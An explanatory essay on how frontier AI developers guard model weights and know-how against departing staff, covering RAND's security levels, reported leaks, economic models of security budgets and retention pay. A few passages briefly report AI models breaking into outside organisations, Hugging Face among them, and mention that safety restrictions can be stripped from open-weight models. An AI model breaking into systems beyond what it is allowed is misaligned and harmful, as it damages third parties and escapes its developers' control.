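# How frontier AI developers protect model weights and know-how when staff leave

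## What a departing employee could take

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Two of their most valuable possessions, model weights and know-how, are easy to copy. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can use them to run the model. Know-how is the methods, code and experience that go into building and running models. A rival who obtains either saves time and money, and a criminal group or hostile government might use a stolen model in ways its developer forbids.

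An employee is an insider, a person with authorised access to a developer's systems, premises or knowledge, until that access ends. Security specialists use the term exfiltration for moving data out of a developer's control without authorisation, which an employee may do when leaving for a competitor. An employee who takes no data may still leave with knowledge the developer would have liked to keep, so it matters a good deal whether someone takes the weights file, documents and code, or only what they remember.

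### The weights file

Training a frontier model is expensive but running one is cheap, and a thief who has the weights pays only to run it. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, gave this as a main reason for concentrating on weights in its study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The study cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who holds the weights also needs computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the architecture, which is the structure of the model before training begins. A recipient might be able to work out the architecture from the weights file.

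Someone who has the weights can also run the model without the developer's supervision. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people who download open-weight models, whose weights are public, can run them on their own machines and remove the safety restrictions. A thief could do the same with stolen weights.

How big is the file? Take a model with one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), stored at two bytes each:

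1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

A 2-terabyte weight file is far larger than a typical office file, but it fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Transferring it takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, or about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. To run the model at a useful speed, the recipient has to hold the whole file in chip memory, which takes at least eleven chips with 192 gigabytes each. Rounding every number to half a byte cuts the file to 500 gigabytes but somewhat reduces the model's quality. RAND counts file size among the defender's advantages because it makes theft slower and easier to notice, though size alone does not prevent theft.

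Most staff who work with a model send it queries or run experiments through software, and RAND judged that most uses do not require free access to read the full weights. Developers could therefore let staff use a model without letting them copy it. Public figures on how many employees can reach the weights at any given developer are hard to find, but one incident gives some indication. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI afterwards encrypted one of the models involved, an internal prototype, and withdrew it from research access. Researchers had evidently been able to work with the prototype until then, but it is unclear from this account whether any of them could have copied it.

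A developer can demand the return of a stolen weights file, and a court can order its deletion, but neither can establish that no other copy exists. The file loses commercial value over time because it contains only one version of a model, and developers often replace their leading models.

### Documents and code

Know-how that someone has written down is more scattered. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion study on know-how, says that know-how is held in source code, documentation, communications and experimental systems, as well as in people. The commentator thezvi reports in *AI #192* that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, a workplace messaging service, through weaknesses in third-party software, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both do much of their building on Slack. If that is right, an ordinary staff login gives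 access to an archive of researchers' discussions about what worked and what failed.

Many more people need the know-how than need the weights. RAND gives the example of the model's architecture, which researchers have to know to look for improvements and engineers have to know to try to make the model run more efficiently. Hiding it from them would stop their work.

The files are also small. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, an article on the investor site Value The Markets, describes an accident in which Anthropic exposed nearly 2,000 source code files, with more than 500,000 lines, for about three hours. The site is not a strong source, but its figures give a sense of scale. Assuming 40 bytes a line, 500,000 lines come to 20 megabytes, which is small enough to attach to an email and a hundred-thousandth of the size of the trillion-parameter weights file.

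An investigator can search a laptop or personal account for copied documents and delete them. As with weights, nobody can rule out another copy, and deleting the documents does not remove what the departing employee remembers from them. Code and design notes help a recipient build a model, but the recipient also needs computing power, training data and a team that can understand another developer's code, which is much more than a thief of weights needs. This material is therefore worth most to another AI developer and rather little to a criminal gang.

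### Knowledge in a person's head

A training method may fit on one page, which an engineer can memorise. Assuming the page takes 3,000 bytes, the 2-terabyte weights file is about 670 million times larger. RAND considered architecture harder to protect than weights, partly because engineers can carry it in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some research insights.

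Some of this knowledge would not make sense written down. People who have trained large models know which promising ideas failed and roughly how much computing power it took to find out. They can also recognise when a training run is going wrong. A new employer with its own chips and data can use this knowledge from the first week, because the person who has it is there to apply it. Unlike stolen weights, which do not improve with time, the knowledge also carries over to the next model.

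Everyone who took part in the work has some of this knowledge and cannot return or delete it. A developer can at most ask a former employee not to disclose or use particular parts of it.

### Who leaves with what

Some departing employees copy files deliberately. The clearest recent allegations concern computer hardware rather than AI models, but the same methods would work equally well on research files. In October 2026, OpenAI told a federal judge in California that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased product (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). The employee had moved more than 100 files to a personal account before returning to Apple, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple*. Apple said it had found no evidence for the claim.

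OpenAI made the accusation in a lawsuit that Apple had filed. According to Mondaq's *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching*, Apple alleges that a vice president emailed himself confidential supplier data before he left for OpenAI, and that an engineer kept his work laptop and then used a flaw in Apple's login system to download dozens of hardware files. OpenAI replied that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". Both companies' accusations remain unproven. The disputes over engineers who left Google and xAI also concerned copied company files.

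Other people take files through carelessness. An engineer forwards notes to a private address to finish something at the weekend, or a home computer keeps syncing a forgotten work folder. The leaver means no harm, but the developer has lost control of the files, and the new employer may end up with them. It can be hard for outsiders to tell this person from a thief. Apple later said that at least 11 more former employees had "retained or used" its information when they went to OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. That wording covers both keeping an old file and using it, which are quite different acts.

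Some departing employees take only their experience. This is lawful because trade secret law protects particular information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. General skill does not qualify, even if the worker acquired it at the employer's expense. Otherwise experienced engineers could hardly move between competitors, as they often do. But a specific secret recipe remains a secret even if the employee has only memorized it, and using it for a rival can still be unlawful.

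It is hard to separate a developer's confidential methods from an employee's general skill. "Clean the data before you add more of it" might be common sense in the field or the result of an expensive confidential experiment, and an employee who says it at a new job may not remember which. Because this knowledge is in the employee's memory, the developer has no download to log or device to inspect. The employee has already learned it by the time they resign, so the developer's two main options are to limit in advance what each person learns or to use contracts to restrict or delay what that person does next.

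### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

A developer has to decide which attackers to protect its weights from. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the attackers' resources and abilities, with each class including the capabilities of those below it. Each class has a corresponding security level (SL1 to SL5).

| Class | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
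|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random | SL1: can probably stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups making untargeted or low-priority attacks | SL2: can probably stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| OC3 | Leading criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
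| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in operations they can run more than 100 times a year | SL4: can probably stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| OC5 | The most capable state institutions, in rare operations with very large resources | SL5: protects against those institutions' top-priority operations |

RAND says it groups disgruntled employees with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the necessary measures overlap only in part. This is partly because an employee usually has few resources and no team of hackers, but begins with access that an outside gang must work to obtain. At SL3, RAND therefore tells defenders to assume that the attacker has unexpected access or abilities. Some of the same measures work against both, because an outsider who has stolen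 an employee's login looks much like the employee.

SL3 is the first level that applies to departing employees. RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that SL2 should stop, and calls them one of the biggest risks for an SL2 system. The experts it interviewed disagreed about how feasible many attacks are, particularly those that work through people, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The insider category is broad, however, and doesn't distinguish between an office employee with a grudge and an engineer who runs the servers where the weights are stored. It also doesn't fit an employee working for a foreign intelligence service well, since that person can draw on the service's resources.

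### The public record on stolen weights

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The two accounts are compatible if a leak does not count as a theft.

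The closest thing to a confirmed theft in the news from the second half of 2026 involves Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other companies. In November it said a breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, dates the discovery of the first of two intrusions to 6 October; in the second, on 24 October, the attackers reached the firm's development machines through an outside cloud provider. Claims Journal connects the incomplete models with the first intrusion. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, lists unfinished model weights among the data the attackers accessed in the incident as a whole, and says they were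 after access tokens to resell.

A company has now confirmed that intruders reached customers' model weights, but those weights were unfinished, and access does not prove that anyone took a usable copy. The reports describe outside criminals and mention neither a departing employee nor a frontier developer losing one of its leading models.

How reassuring so short a list is depends almost entirely on how likely a theft is to become public, which nobody has measured. If each theft has a probability *d* of becoming public, independently of the others, then *n* thefts all stay hidden with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. For illustration, the chance that five thefts all stay hidden is 1 in 100,000 if *d* is 0.9, but 59 per cent if *d* is 0.1.

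*d* must be high for some thefts, such as when a thief posts a leading model online, so the lack of such cases is decent evidence that they are at least rare. But a state that runs a stolen copy on its own servers has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may not know about the theft or may prefer not to disclose it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that estimates based only on detected operations would systematically understate the danger from advanced attackers.

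If an insider copies weights for a single buyer, the theft is probably hard to trace. Know-how is even harder to trace, because a rival that adopts a method soon after hiring someone who knew it may have discovered the method independently.

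## How much to spend on protection

A developer has to decide how much to spend on protecting its weights and know-how without knowing how often they leak. Protection also takes staff time and slows research. Engineers who are building access controls are not improving the model, and researchers lose time waiting for permission to open files. Economists call this kind of trade-off "guns versus butter", after the choice between arming and consuming. *The attack‐and‐defense conflict with the gun‐and‐butter dilemma* (Chowdhury, 2025) describes it as a long-standing central theme of economic thought.

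### Producing and guarding

Economists began studying this question seriously only around 1990, although Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, found a first model of the choice between producing and seizing in a 1954 work. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguished offensive weapons, which people use to take property, from fortifications, which only protect it. Simpler models treat both as one stock of weapons. AI developers are mostly interested in fortifications.

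東 (2012), in *領有権をめぐる紛争と生産性格差*, a Japanese working paper on territorial disputes, sets out the mechanics. Two parties each start with a stock of resources. Each first decides how much to put into defence. Then, having seen the other's defences, each divides what is left between production and attack. The share of its property that a party keeps is

p = h / (h + θg)

where h is its own defence, g is the other party's attack, and θ is how effective a unit of attack is compared with a unit of defence. An attack also destroys a fraction β of whatever the attacker seizes, so the attacker gains less than the owner loses.

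It is easiest to start with the attacker's decision. An attacker spends a first unit of resources on attack only if that unit brings in more than it would have produced. Against property worth V, the first unit captures θV/h, and the attacker keeps a fraction 1 − β of that. If the same unit would otherwise have produced α, nobody attacks as long as

h ≥ (1 − β)θV / α

Deterrence therefore takes fewer resources when attacks are ineffective or destructive, or when the attacker has a better use for its own resources. When both parties have the same technology, full deterrence is worthwhile if θ(1 − β) is at most one half. Above that, the defender does better to tolerate some attack, and it keeps a share of 1/(2θ(1 − β)). If attack is as effective as defence (θ = 1) and destroys a fifth of what it seizes (β = 0.2), the owner keeps 62.5 per cent. If attack destroys half, the owner deters all attacks,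 which Grossman and Kim call a nonaggressive equilibrium. *The Social Benefit of War* (Hoffmann, 2007) derives the same cut-off from a bargaining model that uses their distinction between attack and defence.

The order in which the owner and the attacker act matters a good deal. 東 shows that if they choose defence and attack at the same moment, there is always some attack, because attackers cannot respond to defences they have not seen. If that carries over to AI, a developer that hides its protections completely may still stop thieves but will not discourage them from trying. 東 also finds that when the prize is worth more, both sides spend proportionally more and the owner keeps the same share. On that logic, a developer whose models double in value has to double its spending on protection to keep the same share.

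*Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) extends the theory across generations. In its model, a rich dynasty lives alongside a poorer one that may prey on it, and each generation decides how to use its inherited wealth. The rich dynasty tolerates predation while the predators are relatively poor. Predation gradually shifts wealth to them, making the rich dynasty's property less secure and slowing the growth of its productive capital. Eventually one generation finds it better to spend enough to deter predation. Its property is then secure, but it accumulates capital more slowly than the earlier generations that tolerated predation. A young AI company that neglects security while few rivals could use what leaks may be making a similar choice, and may have to spend more on protection later.

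### Where copying differs from theft

When someone copies a developer's weights, the developer still has them, unlike the owner of stolen grain. It can keep selling access to the model, but it loses part of the value of being the only seller. The buyer of the copy might gain less than the developer loses, as in Grossman and Kim's theory. But a government that could not have built the model at all might gain much more than the developer loses.

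Grossman's *Inventors and Pirates* comes closer to this situation. Each person chooses whether to invent or to copy others' inventions, and inventors divide their time between creating ideas and guarding them. Guarding includes using locks, lawyers and encryption, as well as choosing to work on a less valuable idea because it is harder to copy. When there are n pirates per inventor, an inventor's best ratio of guarding time to creating time is √(θn), where θ now measures how easy piracy is. People switch between inventing and copying until both are equally profitable, which happens when n and the guarding ratio both equal θ. If θ is 0.25, there is one pirate for every four inventors, and inventors spend a fifth of their time guarding. They keep 80 per cent of the value of their ideas, but the total value of ideas created is only 64 per cent of what it would be if everyone invented full time.

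Even Grossman's theory fits AI only loosely. It assumes that pirates and inventors share a fixed amount of sales, but a rival with a stolen model might start a price war, which shrinks total sales and benefits customers. A criminal group that uses the model for fraud doesn't compete for the developer's customers, and its victims bear the harm. The idea of a retained share also fits weights poorly, since a thief needs only one complete copy. It makes more sense to treat p as a probability, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas do when they model conflict as a contest that one side wins. They also noted that, to their knowledge, nobody had estimated the functions for this probability from data. The theory is therefore more useful for showing whether spending should rise or fall than for setting a budget.

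### A simple formula

The following formula is only an illustration and comes from none of these works. A developer has resources R and spends z of them on protection, which leaves R − z for research and products. If it spends nothing on protection, it expects to lose a share λ of its value through leaks. This leakage loss combines how likely a leak is and how much it would cost: a 50 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent of the developer's value gives λ = 0.2. Protection has diminishing returns, and k is the amount of spending that halves the loss. The developer's payoff is

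(R − z)(1 − λk/(k + z))

The first bracket is what the developer produces, and the second is the share it keeps. With k = 5, spending 5 halves the loss, spending 15 cuts it to a quarter, and spending 45 cuts it to a tenth.

At the best z, one more unit of protection saves exactly as much as it costs in output. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero gives

(R − z) × λk/(k + z)² = 1 − λk/(k + z)

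which simplifies to (k + z)² = λk(R + k), so

z = √(λk(R + k)) − k

If λ is below k/(R + k), this is negative, and the developer should spend nothing. With R = 100 and k = 5, the threshold is a little under 5 per cent. The table shows the best choice for several values of λ.

| Leakage loss λ | Best protection spending z | Payoff with best spending | Payoff with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
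| 0.1 | 2.2 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| 0.4 | 9.5 | 78.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.8 | 15.5 | 68.0 | 20.0 |

At the baseline of λ = 0.2, the developer spends 5.2 and ends up with 85.5 instead of 80. Once λ is well above the threshold, the best spending rises less than proportionally with λ because of the square root, so doubling λ from 0.4 to 0.8 raises spending by about 60 per cent. The prospect of staff leaving raises λ, as does anything else that makes leaks more likely or more costly.

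As k increases, the amount a developer should spend first rises and then falls. With λ at 0.2, it should spend 3.5 if k is 1, 5.2 if k is 5, 1.9 if k is 20, and nothing if k is 25. An outsider who sees only a low budget therefore can't tell whether protection is cheap and works well or is so expensive that the developer has given up.

Small errors in spending barely reduce the developer's payoff. Spending 3 instead of the optimal 5.2 lowers it from 85.5 to 84.9, and spending 8 lowers it by almost the same amount. Developers can't be sure of λ and k, but they don't need to find the exact optimum. The formula is a simplification, though. It covers only one period, treats weights and know-how as a single asset, and holds λ fixed, whereas the attackers in Grossman and Kim's model respond to what they see.

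### Losses that fall on outsiders

A developer weighs its own losses when it sets its security budget. It has much less reason to count the losses of people defrauded with a stolen model, or of a country whose adversary obtains one. Suppose outsiders lose three times as much as the developer. The developer's λ is still 0.2, but outsiders' losses add 0.6, so λ for society is 0.8 and the best z is about 15.5, roughly three times what the developer chooses.

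If the developer raises its spending from 5.2 to 15.5, the total payoff to society rises from 57.8 to 68.0. The change would save outsiders about 15, but it would reduce the developer's own payoff from 85.5 to 80.4, so the developer has no commercial reason to make it.

Some protection can't be added in small increments, which can widen the gap further. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, made this argument about SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. He said the cost was a rough guess, and it is now more than two years old.

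Suppose, taking his figure of a third at face value, that spending 33 units would remove the whole loss and spending any less would achieve nothing. A developer with λ = 0.2 is left with 67 if it buys protection and 80 if it doesn't, so it spends nothing. But society, with λ = 0.8, is much better off with protection, at 67 rather than 20. In practice, measures short of SL5 still stop weaker attackers, but against an intelligence service that needs only one way in, spending 20 units can be nearly as useless as spending nothing.

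The smooth formula gives much weaker support for a budget of one third. With k at 5, spending that much is justified only if the total loss is about 2.8 times the developer's entire value, which requires outsiders to lose 13 times as much as the developer. That ratio will seem absurd to people who expect a stolen model to mean mostly cheaper fraud, but not to people who think it could help someone build a biological weapon. Much of the disagreement over whether developers spend enough is about the size of this external loss, which security experts have no special advantage in estimating.

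### Liability, regulation and public money

The textbook remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm it causes. If courts held it fully liable for outsiders' losses, its λ would rise to 0.8 and it would choose to spend 15.5 without being told to. But liability works only when somebody discovers the theft and can connect it to the harm. If that happens in one theft in ten, the developer expects to bear 0.06 of the outsiders' 0.6, which brings its λ to 0.26 and its spending to only 6.7. Quiet theft by a state worries security specialists most and is also the least likely to reach a court. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages deters less as the potential harm approaches the company's whole value.

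A regulator can require particular measures, such as restrictions on who may read the weights, and inspect them in advance, so regulation does not depend on catching the thief. The regulator does need some idea of how well those measures work, and is about as uncertain of that as the developer is. But a rule can be worthwhile without being exactly right, because the payoff is fairly flat near its peak. If a rule made the developer spend 10 instead of 5.2, the developer's payoff would fall by less than 2 per cent, while society would get about 80 per cent of the benefit of moving to the ideal level.

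Two per cent may matter more than it sounds when developers are racing one another. Ladish called this a tragedy of the commons, in which companies that spend heavily on security fall behind those that don't. A binding rule removes this disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not against competitors in countries without such a rule, as developers will certainly point out.

Public funding avoids the competitive problem but can be expensive if it takes the form of a subsidy. To raise protection in the example from 5.2 to 15.5 units, the government would have to pay about 76 per cent of the cost of each unit. It would spend 11.8 units of public money for an increase of 10.2, because part of the subsidy would replace the developer's own spending, which would fall from 5.2 to 3.7.

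Public research that makes protection cheaper looks better. If it halved k from 5 to 2.5, the developer would spend slightly less, 4.7 instead of 5.2, but outsiders' losses would fall from 27.7 to 20.0. Before subtracting the cost of the research, the total for society would rise to 68.7, slightly more than with the ideal level of spending at the old cost of protection. The research could also serve several developers at once, which gives each of them a good reason not to pay for it alone.

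This approach has some expert support. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, ranked public-private partnerships on AI security sixth among the most important priorities. According to the paper, one purpose of such coordination is public investment in measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. A tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights, ranked eighth, is a good candidate for shared research. The top-ranked priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. In Grossman and Kim's terms, this makes attack less attractive without adding fortifications, and no developer can do it alone.

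An obvious weakness of the ranking is that three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias, which is reassuring about the analysis, but a group made up largely of people who work on AI security was still likely to favour more investment in it.

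### The costs of secrecy

Grossman himself, however, concluded that intellectual property rights "probably are too secure", because inventors spend more time guarding their ideas than would maximise the total value of ideas. Guarding mostly moves value from pirates to inventors, and it takes time that inventors could have spent creating. More guarding might also persuade some pirates to become inventors, but when a few people are far more talented than the rest, those pirates would add little as inventors, and the time that the talented people lose is worth more.

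Frontier AI resembles this case in some respects, because a few very well-equipped developers have many would-be imitators. The formula can reproduce the effect. If leaks harm no outsiders, and rivals and their customers gain three quarters of what the developer loses, society's λ is 0.05 and the best spending is about 0.1. The developer still stands to lose 0.2, so it spends 5.2, nearly all of which is wasted from society's point of view.

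Whether a developer spends too little or too much on protection depends on whether a leak harms outsiders more than it benefits the recipients. In Grossman's model, pirates sell copies of ideas and never use them to hurt anyone, so his result has little bearing on the weights of a model that could help people break into computer networks. His result is more persuasive for an ordinary training method that makes models cheaper to build. If that method leaks, competitors avoid repeating some experiments and users may pay less. A method for making models safer probably benefits the public more once everyone has it.

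This distinction is hard to apply, since a method that makes training cheaper also makes dangerous models cheaper to train. But it suggests that the case for spending public money is stronger for protecting a developer's weights than for protecting its know-how. The spending figures also omit some drawbacks of secrecy. Outside researchers cannot check methods they are not allowed to see, and dividing a research team into compartments slows it down.

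### Gordon and Loeb's ceiling

The best-known result on security budgets comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. They considered a company with one set of information to protect, a known loss from a breach, and a known chance of a breach if the company does nothing. They assumed that the company cares only about the average outcome. They also assumed that more spending always lowers the chance of a breach, that each extra unit of spending lowers it by less, and that enough spending brings it as close to zero as the company likes.

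Gordon and Loeb examined two broad families of curves with these properties. In both, the best spending never exceeded 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss without protection. A company that expects to lose 20 should spend at most about 7.4, and the right amount is often well below that. They also found that a company may do best to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information, because the most vulnerable can be too expensive to defend.

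Why 1/e? Write L for the expected loss with no protection and s for the share of it that remains after spending z. At the best z, one more unit of spending reduces the loss by exactly one unit, which is a proportional reduction of 1/(Ls) in what remains. Now assume that later units never cut the remaining loss by a larger percentage than earlier ones did. The average percentage cut up to that point, ln(1/s)/z, is then at least 1/(Ls), which gives

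z ≤ L × s × ln(1/s)

The right-hand side is largest when s = 1/e, where it equals L/e. The mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov proved in 2012 that the ceiling holds for all curves of this kind.

The 37 per cent limit does not hold for every curve relating spending to the probability of a breach. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a curve that met Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but for which the best spending level was half the expected loss. He also showed that relaxing the conditions slightly could push the figure close to 100 per cent. In the same year Kjell Hausken examined cases in which the first units of spending achieve little and later ones achieve more. The best policy can then be to spend nothing up to some level of vulnerability and a large amount above it. The SL5 example follows this pattern. A developer that capped its spending at 37 per cent of expected loss might buy only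 two thirds of a system that works only when complete.

In the illustrative formula, baseline spending is below the ceiling, at 5.2, or 26 per cent of an expected loss of 20. But with λ = 1 and k = 100, the best level of spending is 41 per cent of the expected loss, which is above the ceiling. Gordon and Loeb assume that each unit of protection costs a full unit of money. In the formula, the developer instead gives up a unit of output, some of which would have leaked anyway, so protection costs less than it appears to when a great deal is at stake.

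The ceiling is also based only on the company's own loss. If that expected loss is 20, the company should spend at most 7.4. If losses to outsiders are included, the expected loss is 80 and the ceiling rises to 29. An executive can therefore follow Gordon and Loeb correctly and still spend far too little to protect outsiders.

### Evidence from developers

These figures are hard to compare with what developers spend, because no frontier developer appears to publish its security budget, either in money or as a share of its costs. Headcounts give some indication. Ladish recalled that in 2022 Anthropic's security team was just him and one colleague, both part-time. By early 2024 the team had a few dozen people and planned to double.

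A larger shift came in August 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This is fairly direct evidence of the trade-off, since Anthropic took the engineers from product work and evidently could not hire others quickly enough or did not want to wait. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. The 150 includes engineers moved to reliability and privacy, so the figure overstates the increase in protection for weights and know-how by an unknown amount.

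In August 2026, OpenAI gave up research time for security by pausing internal work on its Astra model wherever that work did not meet strengthened security requirements. It had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of capability under its own safety rules. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had come to light only weeks earlier.

Both companies were responding to alarming discoveries about what their models could do, not to departing staff. In the formula, this amounts to raising λ, which makes the old level of spending too low. Some of the resulting controls may still make it harder for an employee to leave with a file, because a network that a model can't easily send data out of is also harder for a person to copy from. They would do little to protect what the employee remembers.

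## How the chance of staff leaving changes the choice

For leaks through departing staff, the leakage loss λ in the formula for protection spending splits into

λ = q × d × (1 − r)

Here q is the chance that someone leaves with the secret, d is the share of the developer's value that it loses if they do, and r is the share of that damage that it recovers through the courts. (In the first section, d stood for the chance that a theft becomes public.) With resources of 100 and k at 5, as before, the best spending is:

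| Case | q | d | r | λ | Best protection spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Departure twice as likely | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| Courts recover half the damage | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

In practice r is lower than the share of losses recovered in successful lawsuits. If a court would make a rival repay the full loss, but the developer discovers only half of all leaks, r is at most 0.5, and legal fees reduce it further. A court order that stops a rival from using a stolen file also counts towards r if it comes early enough to prevent some of the damage.

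The last row shows what happens when a leaver moves beyond the reach of the courts. Suppose a developer expects to recover half the damage and spends 2.2. If the employee takes the secret to a country whose courts will not enforce the claim, r falls to zero and λ doubles, as it would if the chance of departure doubled. The developer can then expect to end up with 84.3 instead of 91.0. Spending 5.2 from the start would have raised that only to 85.5, so most of the fall comes from being unable to recover damages, not from spending too little.

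A developer rarely knows in advance where leavers will go, so it has to use an average r. If one leak in five goes abroad, r is 0.4 and the best spending is 2.9, about 30 per cent more than if none did. The difference is smaller for knowledge in someone's head, because it is so hard to trace that r is low even for leaks within the country.

Because q, d and 1 − r are multiplied together, halving any one of them raises the developer's payoff from 85.5 to 91.0. Developers can do little about foreign courts, but they can pay people to stay. In this example, it would be worth spending up to 5.9 units on pay to halve the chance of a damaging departure.

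### Paying people to stay

In *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel* (1983), Ariel Pakes and Shmuel Nitzan worked out the theory of using pay to protect know-how. They considered a company that hires a scientist for a project, knowing that the scientist could later use the results at a rival or in a new business. Once the research has succeeded, the company has to offer the scientist at least as much as he or she could earn from the knowledge elsewhere.

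Suppose a leak would cost the developer 60 and earn a rival 40. The rival can offer the employee up to 40 on top of normal pay, while the developer would pay up to 60 extra to prevent the move. The developer therefore keeps the employee by paying a little over 40 extra, which leaves it almost 20 better off than if it had let the employee go.

Now suppose the leak would cost the developer 40 and earn the rival 55. The rival can outbid the developer, and the employee leaves for an extra payment between 40 and 55. Joint profit, meaning both companies' profit before they pay the employee, rises by 15. On this theory, employees move to a rival when the move raises joint profit, so a departure does not prove that the old employer misjudged the salary.

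A leak tends to lower the two companies' joint profit when they sell much the same product to the same customers, because competition pushes down prices. It can raise joint profit if the rival has a better use for the secret. If a method cuts the cost of training by a tenth, a developer that spends 300 a year on training saves 30, and keeps saving 30 after the method leaks. A rival that spends 1,000 saves 100. The developer loses only the profit it gives up to a stronger competitor, which could easily be less than 100. This suggests that people who know how to use computing power efficiently will move to the developers that have the most of it.

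The prospect of a later bidding war can also lower starting pay. A recruit with a one in four chance of learning a secret that will raise their pay by 40 can expect an extra 10 on average. If they expect this and don't mind the risk, they should accept starting pay that is 10 lower, in effect paying for access to the secret in advance. Any such discount is hard to see with experienced AI researchers, because their starting pay also reflects what they learned from previous employers.

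Courts affect the cost of keeping an employee more than who wins the bidding. If the rival in the first example expects to pay 30 in damages, its gain falls from 40 to 10, and the developer can keep the employee for little more than 10. The developer's loss also falls by 30, from 60 to 30, so it still outbids the rival. If the courts can't reach the rival, keeping the employee costs 40 again. *Trade secret protection, multinational firms and international trade* (Klein, 2023) models companies in emerging markets that deal with such threats by offering employees terms that make taking a secret unprofitable.

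Retention pay has a serious gap, though, because an employee who secretly passes files to a foreign government while staying in the job still collects it. It also stops working once the company has paid it out. In a 2025 lawsuit, Elon Musk's AI company xAI accused a former engineer of copying confidential documents on the day that roughly $7 million in cash became available to him, some of it from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, according to SF Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets*. These are allegations, but the sequence is what one would expect if people stay for money they have yet to receive and feel free to leave once they have it.

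Neither bidder has much reason to consider harm to the public. A rival with careless security can win the bidding for someone who knows how to build a dangerous model, and joint profit may rise while everyone else is worse off.

### When more than one person knows

In the earlier example, losing the secret costs the developer 60 and gains a rival 40. If two employees each know the whole secret, either could take it to the rival, so the developer has to pay each of them 40 to prevent a leak. The total of 80 is more than the 60 it would lose from the leak, so it does better to let the secret go. If only one employee knew the secret, the developer could keep it for 40. Telling the second employee therefore costs the developer 20, which is worthwhile only if knowing the secret lets that employee add more than 20 to output.

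Rønde (2001), in *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing*, assumes that the law protects secrets weakly and that competitors may hire the employees who know them. He finds that a company can then profit from sharing its secrets with fewer employees, even though this makes it less efficient. He also finds that giving employees different information is more profitable than giving some employees more information than others.

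Some made-up numbers show why. Divide the secret into two halves, either of which is worth 10 to the rival alone, while the whole is still worth 40. To keep both employees, the developer must pay at least:

| Who knows what | Pay for each employee | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both know everything | 40 and 40 | 80 |
| One knows everything, the other knows half | 40 and 10 | 50 |
| Each knows a different half | 20 and 20 | 40 |

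When each of two employees knows a different half of the secret, the rival has to hire both to get the full 40. The developer can therefore keep both for what it would cost to keep one who knew everything. But somebody usually has to put the halves together. A research lead who sees both has to be paid as someone who knows the whole secret, so dividing the knowledge among the rest of the team may save little.

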